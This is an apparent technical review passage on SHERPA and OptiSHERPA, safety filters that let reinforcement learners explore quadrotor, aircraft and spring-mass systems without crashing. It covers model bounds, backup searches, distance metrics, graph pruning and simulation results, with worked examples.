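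All of this assumes that the designer already has model bounds. When none are available, Nunes estimates the model's error with Gaussian processes, and *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics* (De Buysscher, 2021) combines SHERPA with a model estimated during operation.

### Matching the sensor to the brakes

The bounds determine the warning range the sensor needs. To guarantee a stop, the designer must assume the weakest braking that the bounds allow, here 0.24 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v with braking b is v²/(2b), so the quadrotor needs 3.0 m to stop from its top speed of 1.2 m/s, which is 0.5 m more than its warning range of 2.5 m. With the strongest braking it would need only 1.2 m. A stop within the warning range is guaranteed only from speeds up to √(2 × 0.24 × 2.5), or about 1.1 m/s.

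The delay in changing pitch lowers this limit. If the change takes a full step, the quadrotor flies on for half a second before it starts to slow down, and the highest safe speed drops to about 1.0 m/s. The quadrotor can also avoid a wall by turning. Even at top speed and the slowest turning rate, it can make a quarter turn with a radius of about 1.5 m, which fits within the warning range. In one set of the 2016 simulations, the controller mostly avoided walls by turning. It reversed the pitch only where turning was unreliable, such as when the quadrotor was heading into a corner.

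A designer who wants to rely on braking alone can cap the speed, fit a sensor with a longer range or measure the braking more carefully. If tests showed that the quadrotor always slows at 0.29 m/s² or more, it could stop from 1.2 m/s within the existing range. Of the two bounds on deceleration, only the lower one affects the guaranteed stopping distance. Lowering the upper bound would narrow the spread of the predictions, because the spread depends on the gap between the bounds.

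The length of the prediction can be a tighter limit than the sensor. A guaranteed stop from 1.1 m/s takes 4.6 seconds, but five steps cover only 2.5 seconds. A controller that looks five steps ahead can confirm that braking alone will stop the quadrotor only if its speed is 0.6 m/s or less, even when the wall is far enough away to allow a stop from a higher speed.

### The closeness condition

The closeness condition sets how near to a visited state a backup must end. Pollack reproduces the full definition of a backup from Mannucci's papers. Suppose the agent is at step k, and let [xₖ₊ᵢ] be the set of states predicted for i steps later. A sequence of actions is a backup if it meets two conditions:

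[xₖ₊ᵢ] ⊂ SSSₖ for every i from 1 to m

for every x ∈ [xₖ₊ₘ], there is a p ≤ k such that x − xₚ ∈ [ε]

Here m is the number of steps to the end of the backup, SSSₖ is the known safe set at step k, and xₚ is a visited state. The box [ε] runs from −ε to +ε in each coordinate, with a separate ε for each. The first condition keeps the whole predicted path within the known safe set, and the second is the closeness condition. A backup may instead end within a similar box, [δ], around an equilibrium, a state in which the system can stay at rest, such as a hover for a quadrotor.

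The closeness condition applies to every state in the final predicted set, so it is hard to meet when the set is wide. Different parts of the set may be close to different visited states, but if only one visited state is nearby, the set can be at most 2ε wide. In that case, a quadrotor backup that brakes for three steps needs an ε of about 0.20 m in position and 0.27 m/s in speed. For five steps, it needs about 0.56 m and 0.45 m/s. Storing fewer visited states makes a match harder to find. In the later experiments, Pollack stored one only every 0.3 seconds to save memory.

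There is no formula for choosing ε. According to Pollack, a small ε makes a backup very hard to find, while a large one lets backups end too far from the states already explored. For the chain of masses, the thesis uses 0.1 m with either 0.1 or 0.2 m/s. For a simulated quadrotor whose tilt and speed have to stay within limits, it uses 5° for tilt, 10° per second for tilt rate and 0.5 m/s for speed.

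A large ε is dangerous because a state close to a survivable one may not itself be survivable. Suppose the quadrotor has previously been 2 m from a wall, flying towards it at 0.5 m/s. With the three-step values of ε, a backup could end as near as 1.8 m from the wall at 0.77 m/s. The quadrotor can still stop from there, since it needs at most 1.24 m. With the five-step values, the backup could end 1.44 m from the wall at 0.95 m/s, where stopping could take up to 1.88 m. This backup would satisfy the closeness condition but could still lead to a collision. The designer can therefore enlarge ε only so far to compensate for a wide prediction. Beyond that limit, the designer needs a shorter backup or a better model.

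### Weighting the coordinates

A difference of 1 m and a difference of 1 m/s are not comparable until the designer decides how much each should count. In the closeness condition, the separate values of ε settle this. The 2016 paper uses a distance with explicit weights instead. It divides the range of each continuous coordinate into equal intervals, numbers them, and measures the distance between two states as

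d = √(Σ ρᵢ²(τᵢ − τ′ᵢ)²)

where τᵢ and τ′ᵢ are the interval numbers of the two states in coordinate i, and ρᵢ is the weight of that coordinate. A large weight has the same kind of effect as a small ε.

Coordinates that are hard to control get the largest weights, because a deviation in them takes longest to correct. For the quadrotor, the weights are 5 for each of the two position coordinates, 2 for speed, and 1 each for heading and pitch, which the controller can change directly. In the aircraft, moving the elevator, the control surface on the tail, first changes how fast the nose rises or falls. This changes the angle of attack, and the altitude responds only after that. The aircraft's weights are 6 for altitude, 4 for pitch angle, 2 for angle of attack and 1 for pitch rate.

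Converting such weights back into physical units is useful because their effect depends as much on the size of the intervals as on the weights themselves. The quadrotor's intervals are 0.5 m, 0.12 m/s and 18° wide, so a difference of half a metre in one position coordinate counts as much as 0.3 m/s in speed or a quarter turn in heading. If the designer halved the width of the position intervals and kept the same weights, position would count twice as much. Angles need special care because the formula takes a plain difference, so it treats headings of 179° and −179° as 358° apart, although they are only 2° apart.

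Sensible weights do not prevent every problem. The 2016 paper used the distance to rank actions, not as a pass-or-fail test, and the controller tended to repeat whatever it had done first. If the quadrotor began with a turn, it often kept turning in the same circle, which was safe but ended its exploration. In one aircraft run, the controller settled into a gentle descent because each new state was close to the last one. The large weight on altitude slowed the descent but did not stop it. After about 27 seconds, the aircraft reached the edge of the region known to be safe. The controller could no longer find a safe action, switched to random ones and broke the altitude limit. A distance to the nearest visited state cannot rule out this kind of drift, because each state the aircraft passes through is added to the visited states.

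### Recognising a bad setting

Most wrong settings lead either to crashes or to an agent that barely explores. The table lists the likely symptoms and a check for each.

| Fault | What the user would observe | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model bounds too narrow | Crashes after actions that SHERPA had approved | Look for measured states outside the predicted set |
| Model bounds too wide | SHERPA rejects most actions and seldom finds a backup | Rerun in simulation with an exact model |
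| Warning range too short | The warning comes on, no backup turns up, and a crash follows | Compare the range with the guaranteed stopping distance at top speed |
| Warning range too long for the space | The warning is almost always on and the known safe set stops growing | Compare the range with the width of the free space |
| ε too small | SHERPA seldom finds a backup, even with a good model | Compare 2ε with the width of the predicted set |
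| ε too large | Backups end in states from which there is no further backup | Calculate the stopping distance at the edge of the box |
| Coordinates badly scaled | The agent repeats one manoeuvre or drifts steadily towards a limit | Convert the weights into metres, degrees and metres per second |

Bounds that are too narrow are the most dangerous of these faults, because SHERPA keeps approving actions without detecting the problem. Suppose a weak battery reduces the quadrotor's braking to 0.15 m/s². According to the model, the quadrotor is guaranteed to stop from 1.0 m/s within 2.1 m, but it actually needs 3.3 m. If it starts to brake 2.5 m from a wall, it hits the wall at 0.5 m/s. The fault can be detected after the first half-second of braking, when the speed is 0.925 m/s, above the predicted maximum of 0.88 m/s. One such reading shows that the bounds (or the speed sensor) are wrong, so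 it makes sense to test braking far from any wall and log every prediction. A log with no violations is weaker evidence that the bounds are right, since it covers only the conditions in which the vehicle has flown.

The Delft simulations provide little evidence about this fault. In the 2016 tests, each run drew the true acceleration and turning rate from within the assumed ranges, so the bounds were always correct. The bounds for the chain of masses were also guaranteed to be correct in Pollack's first experiments. The clearest warning is still the crashes of the real quadrotor that Akametalu and colleagues flew with a different safety method.

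Wider bounds also led to more crashes with OptiSHERPA, the successor to SHERPA that ranks actions instead of insisting on a backup. When Pollack tested it on the three masses, the system crashed in 60% of 25 learning runs with an uncertainty of 1%, and in more than 90% with an uncertainty of 25%. But SHERPA can run short of backups even when the bounds are not too wide. When Pollack gave it an exact model of the same system, only 2 of 10 runs lasted the full 20 seconds, because the random search often failed to find a backup within the number of attempts it was allowed.

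## How SHERPA accepts or rejects an action

SHERPA is a safety filter that either passes the learner's proposed action on to the machine or replaces it. It passes an action only if, before the agent moves, it has found a backup, meaning a way back that works from every state the action might lead to.

### The loop

At each step the agent stores its current state as visited. If the warning signal is off, it also adds everything within warning range to the known safe set. The policy then proposes an action, and the bounding model predicts the set of states that could follow. If any part of that set lies outside the known safe set, SHERPA rejects the action without looking for a backup.

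If the action passes this check, SHERPA generates random sequences of actions and predicts where each would take the machine. The predictions start from the whole set of possible next states, because the actual next state is still unknown. A sequence counts as a backup if every predicted state along the way lies in the known safe set and the final states meet the closeness condition. SHERPA stops at the first sequence that qualifies, stores it in place of the old backup and lets the agent take the action.

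If a set number of sequences all fail, SHERPA tries a different action. If a set number of actions fail too, it carries out the backup it stored at the last successful step. That backup is still usable because SHERPA tested it from every state the last action could have led to, including the one the agent is in now.

```
Given: a policy, a bounding model, a warning signal W,
       known safe set K, visited states V, stored backup B

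At every step, in state x:
    add x to V
    if W = 0: add all states within warning range of x to K

    for i = 1 to N:                       (at most N actions)
        u = the policy's action if i = 1, otherwise another action
        X = set of possible next states after u
        if part of X lies outside K: go to the next i

        for j = 1 to M:                   (at most M sequences per action)
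            C = a random sequence of actions
            P = the predicted sets of states when C starts from X
            if every set in P lies inside K
               and the last set meets the closeness condition:
                   B = C
                   take action u and go to the next step

    carry out B
```

Pollack allowed 10 actions per step and 30 sequences per action, and Nunes allowed 10 actions and 40 sequences. A backup takes several steps to carry out, and in Pollack's version SHERPA uses that time to look for another backup, starting from the states where the current one should end.

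### The safety argument

The argument for SHERPA's safety starts with an agent that is in a non-fatal state and holds a valid backup. If SHERPA approves an action, the true next state lies in the predicted set, which is inside the known safe set. The new backup works from every state in the predicted set, so the agent is again in a non-fatal state with a valid backup, and the same argument applies to the next step. If SHERPA approves no action, the agent follows the stored backup through the known safe set and arrives close to a state it has visited.

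The agent also had a backup in that earlier state, which led close to a state it had visited even earlier, and so on back to the start. If every backup ended exactly at a visited state, the agent could follow this chain back to the starting state, so no visited state could be lead-to-fatal unless the starting state was. But backups end only near visited states, and the next backup in the chain may not work from a slightly different position or speed.

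The argument needs all of these assumptions:

- The starting state is not lead-to-fatal, and the agent has a backup there. A quadrotor that starts in a hover can simply keep hovering.
- The set predicted by the bounding model always contains the true next state.
- When the warning signal is off, there is no fatal state within range, and none appears there later.
- The agent knows its own state accurately, or the predictions allow for the measurement error.
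- Nothing fatal happens between steps. The definition of a backup checks predicted states only at the end of each step, and a quadrotor at 1.2 m/s covers 0.6 m in half a second. It could hit a thin pole even though both ends of the step were clear.
- Every state that meets the closeness condition is survivable.
- SHERPA always finds a new backup before the stored one runs out, and each search finishes before the next action is due.

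A designer can check most of these before the machine moves, or make them true by adding a margin. The last one depends on a random search during operation. If the search fails for too long, the guarantee lapses even if the model and the sensor are correct.

### One decision worked through

Suppose the simulated quadrotor with the 2.5 m warning range is flying straight towards a wall at the 5 m mark. It is at 3 m and moving at 0.8 m/s. The 0.5 s step and the acceleration bounds (0.24 to 0.6 m/s²) are the same as before. The warning is now on, but it was off at 2.4 m, so the known safe set extends to 4.9 m. The calculation again ignores steering and the delay in pitching.

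The policy proposes to accelerate. In the worst case the quadrotor accelerates strongly now and brakes weakly afterwards:

speed after one step = 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 m/s

position after one step = 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.5² ≈ 3.48 m

stopping point = 3.48 + 1.1²/(2 × 0.24) ≈ 6.0 m

The table compares this with the two other actions.

| Action | Worst-case position and speed after one step | Worst-case stopping point | Stops before the wall at 5 m? |
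|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3.48 m, 1.10 m/s | 6.0 m | No |
| Coast | 3.40 m, 0.80 m/s | 4.7 m | Yes |
| Brake | 3.37 m, 0.68 m/s | 4.3 m | Yes |

Accelerating passes SHERPA's first check because the predicted next states are all well inside the known safe set. It fails in the search for a backup because of the closeness condition. Three steps of braking would leave the quadrotor no further than 4.86 m, still inside the known safe set, but it could be moving at 0.74 m/s only 14 cm from the wall. A search that checked only the path would accept this sequence, and the quadrotor would hit the wall during the following step.

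SHERPA next tries coasting, which always leaves room to stop but must also meet the closeness condition. Suppose the designer has set ε to 0.25 m and 0.3 m/s. After one step of coasting and three of braking, the quadrotor is somewhere between 3.93 and 4.33 m, at a speed between −0.10 and 0.44 m/s. If it has previously passed 4.1 m at 0.15 m/s, all of these states are within ε of that state, and SHERPA accepts the action. If it has never been beyond 3 m, the nearest visited state is more than 0.9 m away, so the sequence fails.

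A backup may also end near a hover, even in a place the quadrotor has never been. But a backup is a fixed sequence of actions, and the strength of the brakes is uncertain. A sequence long enough to stop a quadrotor with weak brakes will send one with strong brakes backwards. From 0.8 m/s, the best choice is four steps of braking, which leaves a speed between −0.40 and 0.32 m/s. If the box around a hover also allows only 0.3 m/s, this backup fails too. Braking immediately does not help, because the action is then just the first of the same four braking steps.

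With these settings, SHERPA would not have let the quadrotor reach 0.8 m/s on its first flight towards the wall. It would approve one step of acceleration from a hover, because one step of braking then brings the quadrotor to within 0.20 m and 0.18 m/s of its starting state. But on new ground it would already reject acceleration from 0.3 m/s, because two steps of braking could leave the quadrotor moving forwards at 0.36 m/s and three could leave it moving backwards at 0.48 m/s. The quadrotor therefore has to explore new ground slowly, and the states it visits at low speed make faster flights acceptable later. Mannucci and colleagues (2016) present this caution as a benefit, since SHERPA discards extreme commands in favour of more careful ones.

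### Results in simulation

SHERPA's developers first tested it on a simplified quadrotor in simulation. The 2018 paper by Mannucci and colleagues reports that the quadrotor avoided the dangerous states. The paper also describes SHERPA as insufficient for systems with more complex dynamics and introduces OptiSHERPA for those.

A safe exploration method must also leave the agent free enough to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning based Algorithm with Safety Handling and Risk Perception*, Shyamsundar, Mannucci and van Kampen (2016) combined SHERPA with Q-learning in a simulated navigation task. The agent explored safely, and after 5,000 iterations its value estimates were within 10% of the optimal values. SHERPA therefore left the agent enough freedom to come close to the best solution, at least in this task.

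Nunes's test was less favourable. Its task came from Mannucci's doctoral thesis (2017), *Safe Online Robust Exploration for Reinforcement Learning Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. A quadrotor explores a vertical slice of a room, 3 m wide and 2 m high. It starts at rest in the middle and controls its thrust and tilt. An episode ends when it hits a wall or reaches a time limit. The policy was completely random, with or without SHERPA, so the test measured only how long SHERPA could keep the quadrotor in the air.

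| Controller in Nunes's test | Mean episode length (steps) | Gain over random actions | Crashes per 1,000 steps, if every episode ended in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 148.0 | – | 6.8 |
| SHERPA, looking 5 steps ahead | 171.5 | 16% | 5.8 |
| SHERPA, looking 10 steps ahead | 216.0 | 46% | 4.6 |

Each average comes from 10,000 episodes, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Nunes concludes that SHERPA is very effective at prolonging survival even with a poor policy. But a real drone that crashed every few hundred steps would not last long enough to learn much. The gain is also far smaller than we would expect from the safety argument, since a drone using SHERPA would never crash if all the method's assumptions held.

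A random policy is an unusually hard test because, unlike a learner that improves, it doesn't propose fewer dangerous actions over time. The original papers also report better results on tasks of the same general kind. SHERPA's results depend on the number of steps it looks ahead, the search limits and the closeness condition, so success in one simulation is weak evidence that it will succeed in another with different settings.

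### Why crashes remained

Nunes attributes most of the crashes to momentum. In some runs the quadrotor gathered so much horizontal or vertical speed that its limited thrust could no longer stop it. The room leaves little space to recover. With zero thrust, a quadrotor that starts 1 m above the floor lands after 0.45 s. After 0.3 s it has fallen 0.44 m and reached 2.9 m/s. To stop in the remaining 0.56 m, it needs an upward thrust of about 1.8 times its weight, and if it has tilted, part of the thrust pushes it sideways. Air resistance in Nunes's model hardly slows the quadrotor.

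Looking further ahead helped because SHERPA could detect a dangerous build-up of speed while there was still room to correct it. However, each prediction then takes longer to compute and, with an uncertain model, is less precise.

A valid backup would have had to include a way to slow the quadrotor down, so momentum alone does not explain why SHERPA allowed such speeds. Either the search found no new backup before the old one ran out, or a backup ended close to a visited state that was lead-to-fatal. The second failure is possible because SHERPA stores every state the agent visits, including those the quadrotor passes through once it is falling too fast to recover. A backup that ends near one of these states still meets the closeness condition.

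Pollack's experiments show the first failure in detail. The task was to make the chain of three masses follow a set motion for 20 seconds. To help SHERPA, Pollack limited each backup to at most three blocks of 20 time steps, with constant forces within a block, because forces that change at random at every step are little more than noise. Pollack also gave SHERPA an exact model of the system and only five force levels to choose from for each mass, so that it would try the strong pushes needed near a limit reasonably often.

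Even so, SHERPA carried out backups throughout a typical run. It did so because it had used up its 300 tries without finding a backup for any new action, not because it perceived danger. A full-length backup lasted 60 steps, which gave SHERPA time to test up to 18,000 candidates for the next one. It often found one, but in most runs it eventually failed to. With nothing left to carry out, it repeated its last input, which took the system into a lead-to-fatal state and then a crash.

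The search may have struggled because it tried so few of the possible sequences. With five force levels for each of three masses, there are 125 combinations per block and almost two million sequences of three blocks. A search of 300 sequences covers about 0.015% of them. With a single mass, there are only 125 three-block sequences.

The closeness condition makes the search harder still, because a backup has to end close to a visited state in every coordinate at once. As a rough illustration, suppose a random sequence has a 30% chance of ending close enough in any one coordinate, independently of the others. For a single mass, with one position and one speed, 9% of sequences succeed, and 30 tries have a 94% chance of finding at least one. For three masses, with six coordinates, only 0.07% succeed, so the chance of finding at least one is 2% in 30 tries and 20% in 300.

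When Pollack repeated the experiment with a single mass, SHERPA worked as intended. In a typical run, the mass started at high speed and SHERPA immediately carried out a backup, pushing it one way and then the other. It then returned control to the learner and found a backup for the learner's actions at every remaining step. The learner quickly reached the optimal control law. But a single mass on a spring is naturally stable, so this system was much easier to keep safe.

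### Does the need for a backup restrict exploration too much?

In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) say that methods that guarantee safety by switching between backup controllers restrict exploration too much, and they cite the 2018 SHERPA paper as an example. They make this criticism in part of one sentence in their review of earlier work, and their experiments do not include SHERPA.

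Their own method corrects the learner's action by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. It describes the safe region with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. Each action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, for example, the margin to the edge can shrink by at most 10% per step. The agent may therefore approach the edge, but more and more slowly, and it never has to return to a state it has visited. If the learner's action already meets the condition, the method leaves it unchanged.

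This is less restrictive than SHERPA but requires stronger assumptions. To supply h, the designer must know the safe region in advance and be sure that some available action always keeps the system inside it. SHERPA is meant for cases where the agent has to discover the safe region as it goes. Cheng and colleagues' model of the dynamics can be poor, because their method learns the error from data, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

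The best evidence for the objection is Pollack's experiment with three masses. The learner had already found the optimal control law, which would have kept the system safe without help. But SHERPA could rarely find the backup it needed to confirm this, so the learner almost never had control, and SHERPA's own interventions often caused the crash. Both problems came from the failed search, though. Following the learner's control law would have returned the system to familiar states, so a search that tried that law before any random sequences might have succeeded.

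Other shields also intervene often. *PA-SaR* (2026) describes robots that search a simulated disaster area, with a conventional model-based controller as the backup. In tests on 250 new scenarios, its shield replaced about 37% of the learned policy's proposed actions. A second version switched to the backup permanently after 40 steps in a row without seeing new ground. In that version, the backup supplied about 65% of all commands. Neither figure measures how many of the replaced actions would have done harm.

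A return requirement can also help an agent explore. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* compares several simulated rovers on a 120 by 70 m area of Mars with a crater and a hill. One rover avoided unsafe steps but did not have to be able to return. It soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target and explored little after that. A second rover, which did have to be able to return, explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A third met the same safety requirements as the second but did not seek measurements that could enlarge its safe area, and it covered only a small part of the ground in the same number of steps. SHERPA leaves the choice of where to explore to the learner's policy, so an agent may stay in a small area even when SHERPA would permit it to go further.

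How much SHERPA restricts the learner therefore depends heavily on the system. In one typical run of Nunes's quadrotor, SHERPA approved 291 single actions and used a backup only 9 times, though some of the 291 may have been SHERPA's substitutes for actions it had rejected. In a system with few coordinates, SHERPA mainly limits the agent's speed, since the agent has to cover new ground slowly before it can go faster. In a system with many coordinates, SHERPA may leave the learner almost no control.

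Part of the restriction is avoidable. In Pollack's experiments, SHERPA returned control only at the end of a backup, which could last 60 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes a shield that returns control to the learned policy as soon as this is safe, so a robot that has begun to slow down does not have to stop. SHERPA could do the same by testing the learner's proposal at every step of a backup. Interrupting the backup would add no risk under SHERPA's assumptions, because the rest of it remains valid until SHERPA finds a replacement. This would shorten interventions, but it would not help when the search finds no replacement.

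## Acting when no backup can be found

SHERPA's safety depends on continually finding backups, but on some machines the search fails most of the time. It can miss a backup by chance because SHERPA tests only a small share of the possible sequences. It can also fail when a control affects a safety-limited quantity only through several intermediate ones, because a short backup ends before the machine has responded and a long one is hard to predict.

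### Control through a chain

Altitude control has this problem, because the elevator changes an aircraft's altitude only by way of its pitch rate and angle of attack. The 2016 paper on safety metrics by Mannucci and colleagues models an aircraft flying at a constant 300 ft/s with four equations:

ḣ = 300(θ − α)

θ̇ = q

α̇ = −0.64α + 0.938q − 0.0014δ

q̇ = −1.568α − 0.879q − 0.1137δ

A dot marks a rate of change. The altitude is h, the pitch angle θ, the angle of attack α, the pitch rate q and the elevator deflection δ. The difference θ − α is the flight path angle, the slope at which the aircraft climbs or descends. The elevator deflection does not appear in the equation for altitude.

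The table shows what happens when an aircraft in level flight suddenly applies its strongest nose-up command, a deflection of 4°. The values are calculated from the equations for illustration. The deflection is in degrees and the other angles are in radians.

| Time after the command | Pitch rate | Change in angle of attack | Flight path angle | Altitude gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 6.7°/s | 1.0° | 0.04° | almost none |
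| 0.5 s | 9.9°/s | 2.4° | 0.3° | 0.15 ft |
| 1.0 s | 13.9°/s | 6.9° | 2.0° | 2.8 ft |

After half a second, the aircraft has gained less than two inches. To level off from a 4° descent, it has to hold this command for about 1.3 seconds, and it loses 20 ft while doing so. Its nose is still rotating upwards at that point, so a backup that ends in steady flight also needs a nose-down command at the right moment. A random search seldom produces such a sequence, and the predicted set of states widens with each step. Pollack notes that SHERPA's conditions for a backup are unlikely to hold when the dynamics are slow or the model is very uncertain.

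### How OptiSHERPA ranks actions

OptiSHERPA is based on the idea that the least bad action sequence is better than none. It keeps SHERPA's warning signal, bounding model and known safe set, but ranks sequences instead of passing or failing them. At each decision, it compares a fixed number of candidates, including one from the learner, and carries out the first action of the best one. It uses one safety metric while the warning is off and another while it is on.

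While the warning is off, OptiSHERPA favours sequences that stay close to familiar states. Its distance metric is

d = ‖v ⊙ (xₚ − c)‖ + η‖v ⊙ r‖

where xₚ is a known state, c is the centre of the predicted set and r is half the set's width in each coordinate. The vector v holds the weights of the coordinates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The number η, which is below 1, determines how heavily an uncertain prediction counts against a sequence. OptiSHERPA adds up d over the steps of each sequence and prefers the lowest total.

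Suppose a quadrotor has previously been 3.0 m from its starting point at 0.3 m/s, η is 0.5, both weights are 1, and each sequence has a single step. The first sequence should take it to between 3.0 and 3.4 m at 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. The centre of this set is 0.2 from the known state and the spread adds 0.14, so d is 0.34. The second sequence should take it to between 2.5 and 3.7 m at −0.2 to 0.8 m/s. Its centre is 0.1 from the known state, but the spread adds 0.39, so d is 0.49. If ε were 0.25 m and 0.3 m/s, SHERPA would reject both sequences because parts of both sets lie too far from the known state. OptiSHERPA chooses the first sequence because its d is smaller.

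When the warning comes on, the evasion metric takes over. The designer divides the state space into regions, such as safe, unknown and fatal, and gives the more dangerous regions larger weights. The score of a sequence is

E = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where Vᵢ is the volume of the predicted path that lies in region i and wᵢ is the weight of that region. The lowest score wins. With weights of 1, 10 and 1,000, a path of volume 1 that is 80% safe and 20% unknown scores 2.8. A path of the same volume that is 99% safe and 1% fatal scores about 11, so OptiSHERPA would rather enter unknown territory. In the version that Pollack describes, the final predicted set must also lie entirely in the safe region.

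The chosen sequence is not guaranteed to be a true backup. It may end in a state from which no safe sequence continues, so the step-by-step argument for SHERPA's safety no longer applies. In return, each decision takes a fixed amount of computation.

In 2018, Mannucci and colleagues tested OptiSHERPA on a simulated aircraft altitude task and reported that it can handle such complex systems safely. OptiSHERPA did much worse in Pollack's tests on the chain of three masses, with crashes in most runs even when the model bounds were narrow. SHERPA failed somewhat more often on the same system, but the samples are too small to establish that OptiSHERPA was safer.

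Pollack's settings also show how a ranking can give the learner some freedom. OptiSHERPA compared 20 sequences and accepted the learner's if it ranked in the top 25%, meaning the top five. This share rose by 0.05 percentage points per time step, so it would reach 100% after 1,500 of the 2,000 steps in a full run. From then on, OptiSHERPA could override the learner only in response to a warning. In one successful run, OptiSHERPA was in control for most of the first half. The commands were erratic during this time, mainly because it replaced the learner's actions with random sequences.

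### Turning the state space into a graph

OptiSHERPA still has to predict the outcome of every candidate while the machine is running. The 2016 paper on safety metrics does most of that work beforehand. It divides the state space into equal boxes, or tiles, and calculates which tiles each action can lead to.

For the quadrotor, the two position coordinates, speed and heading are each divided into 20 intervals. With three pitch settings, that makes 20⁴ × 3 = 480,000 tiles. For the aircraft, four coordinates with 25 intervals each make 390,625 tiles. The number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, as it does in reachability analysis, so six coordinates with 25 intervals each would need about 244 million.

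For each tile and action, the bounding model then predicts every state that could follow from anywhere in the tile, and the graph links the tile to every tile that contains any of these states. If any of the predicted states fall outside the grid, the graph omits that action for that tile.

This is quick to compute when the tiles have equal width. If a coordinate rises by between a and b in one step and its tiles have width Δ, the tile number rises by at least a/Δ rounded down and at most b/Δ rounded up. For example, the quadrotor's speed can rise by 0.12 to 0.30 m/s in a step of 0.5 s, and its speed tiles are 0.12 m/s wide, so the tile number rises by 1 to 3.

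Rounding makes the prediction less precise, especially when the tiles are large compared with the movement in one step. The aircraft's altitude tiles are 6.4 ft high and its time step is 0.1 s. An aircraft sinking at 5 ft/s loses 0.5 ft per step, but it may start near the bottom of a tile, so the graph has to allow for a drop of one tile. After five steps, the graph has to allow for a drop of up to five tiles, or 32 ft, although the aircraft has lost only 2.5 ft. Mannucci and colleagues recognise that large tiles artificially speed up the dynamics and advise designers to balance tile size against the time step.

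While the machine is running, the controller looks up where each candidate command could lead and scores the final collection of tiles. Each candidate is a constant command, which repeats one action for three, four or five steps. The quadrotor has five actions and therefore 15 candidates, and the aircraft, with four elevator settings, has 12. Allowing any mixture of the quadrotor's actions over five steps would give 3,125 sequences. Mannucci and colleagues argue that over so few steps a constant command shows the effect of an action more clearly than a mixture, whose actions may work against each other. The controller carries out only the first action of the best command, then observes the new state and chooses again.

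### Scoring a command

The paper introduces two metrics for this choice. The proximity metric prefers states like those already visited, much like OptiSHERPA's distance metric. For a predicted collection of tiles C with central tile c, it is

P(C) = −min d(c, v) − η max d(c, v′)

where v ranges over the visited tiles, v′ ranges over the tiles in C, and d is the weighted distance between tile numbers. The first term measures how far the centre is from the nearest visited tile. The second is a penalty for spread, and η is 0.3 for the quadrotor. Scores are never positive, and the controller picks the highest.

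The paper's example has two coordinates, with weights 2 and 1. One visited tile is two tiles from c in the first coordinate and four in the second, so its weighted distance is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Another is four tiles away in the first coordinate only, so its weighted distance is 8. The first tile therefore counts as nearer, although the second is closer on the unweighted grid. If the furthest tile in C is one tile from c in each coordinate, its weighted distance is √5, or about 2.2. With η at 0.3, the total score is −5.7 − 0.7 = −6.4, using the rounded values.

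The proximity metric does not measure danger, because a visited tile may be right next to a wall. The controller therefore needs a separate check that rejects or heavily penalises commands that may lead to unsafe tiles.

The operative metric builds the danger into the score. Each tile has one of four values, and in both of the paper's tests these were:

| Status of the tile | Value |
|---|---|
| Explored: the agent has been there | 1 |
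| Safe: the warning was off and the whole tile was within range | 0 |
| Unknown: the agent has no information about it | −100 |
| Possibly fatal: the warning was on and at least part of the tile was within range | −1,000,000 |

The agent updates these values at every step. A warning does not show where the danger is, so every unknown tile within range becomes possibly fatal, including harmless ones. The score of a command is the average value of the tiles it may lead to:

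O(C) = (sum of the values of the tiles in C) / (number of tiles in C)

Suppose one command may lead to one explored tile and three safe ones, for a score of 0.25. A second may lead to three explored tiles and one unknown one, for a score of −24.25. A third may lead to nine explored tiles and one possibly fatal one, for a score of about −100,000. The controller chooses the first. A possibly fatal tile is almost a veto, since it keeps the average below −100, the worst score possible without such a tile, unless the collection has about 10,000 tiles or more. Among safe commands, the preference for explored tiles is very slight, so the agent can move freely within the known safe set.

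### Pruning the graph

Omitting actions that leave the grid does not remove lead-to-fatal states, because every permitted action from a tile may still lead to a fatal state a few steps later. *Graph based dynamic policy for UAV navigation* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) removes these states for unmanned aerial vehicles by graph pruning. The procedure first deletes each sink, a tile with no permitted actions left. It then deletes every action that could lead to a deleted tile. This may create new sinks, so the procedure repeats until there are none.

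For example, a vehicle moves along a row of squares with a wall just beyond square 4. At each step, it can change its speed by at most one square per step, and then it moves at the new speed. On square 4 at speed 2, it hits the wall even if it brakes, so this state is a sink. Square 3 at speed 3 and square 4 at speed 3 are sinks for the same reason. The first round deletes these sinks but keeps square 2 at speed 3, because the vehicle can brake to speed 2 and reach square 4 without crashing. However, square 4 at speed 2 has been deleted, so the second round deletes square 2 at speed 3 as well. Square 3 at speed 2 remains, because the vehicle can brake to speed 1 and then to 0.

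After pruning, every remaining tile has at least one action whose possible outcomes all stay in the graph. If the bounding model is correct, the agent can keep going indefinitely, and checking an action takes only a table look-up. Pollack describes this as preserving ergodicity, but it guarantees only that the agent can always continue safely, since a pruned graph may still contain a one-way passage.

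Pruning requires the designer to know the dangerous limits beforehand. A designer can realistically know an aircraft's stall angle, but not the location of walls in an unmapped building, where the agent still needs a warning signal. If the tiles are too large or the model bounds are too wide, pruning may delete most of the graph. The metrics paper does not use pruning, so its controllers could still choose actions that led to a dead end.

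### Results in the room and in the air

Mannucci and colleagues tested both metrics on the simulated quadrotor and aircraft. The quadrotor started in the middle of its 10 m room at 0.4 to 0.6 m/s, facing in a random direction, and had to survive for 300 steps, or 150 seconds. The aircraft started in level flight and had to survive for 600 steps, or 60 seconds. It had to stay within 80 ft of its initial altitude and keep its angle of attack between −15° and 12°. The effect of its elevator could differ from the nominal value by up to 5%. Every action came from the metrics, so the tests measured survival, not how well a learner would perform under their supervision.

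| Controller in Mannucci and colleagues' tests | Runs completed | Mean length (steps) | Shortest run (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, random actions | – | 19.3 | – |
| Quadrotor, operative metric | 100% | 300 | 300 |
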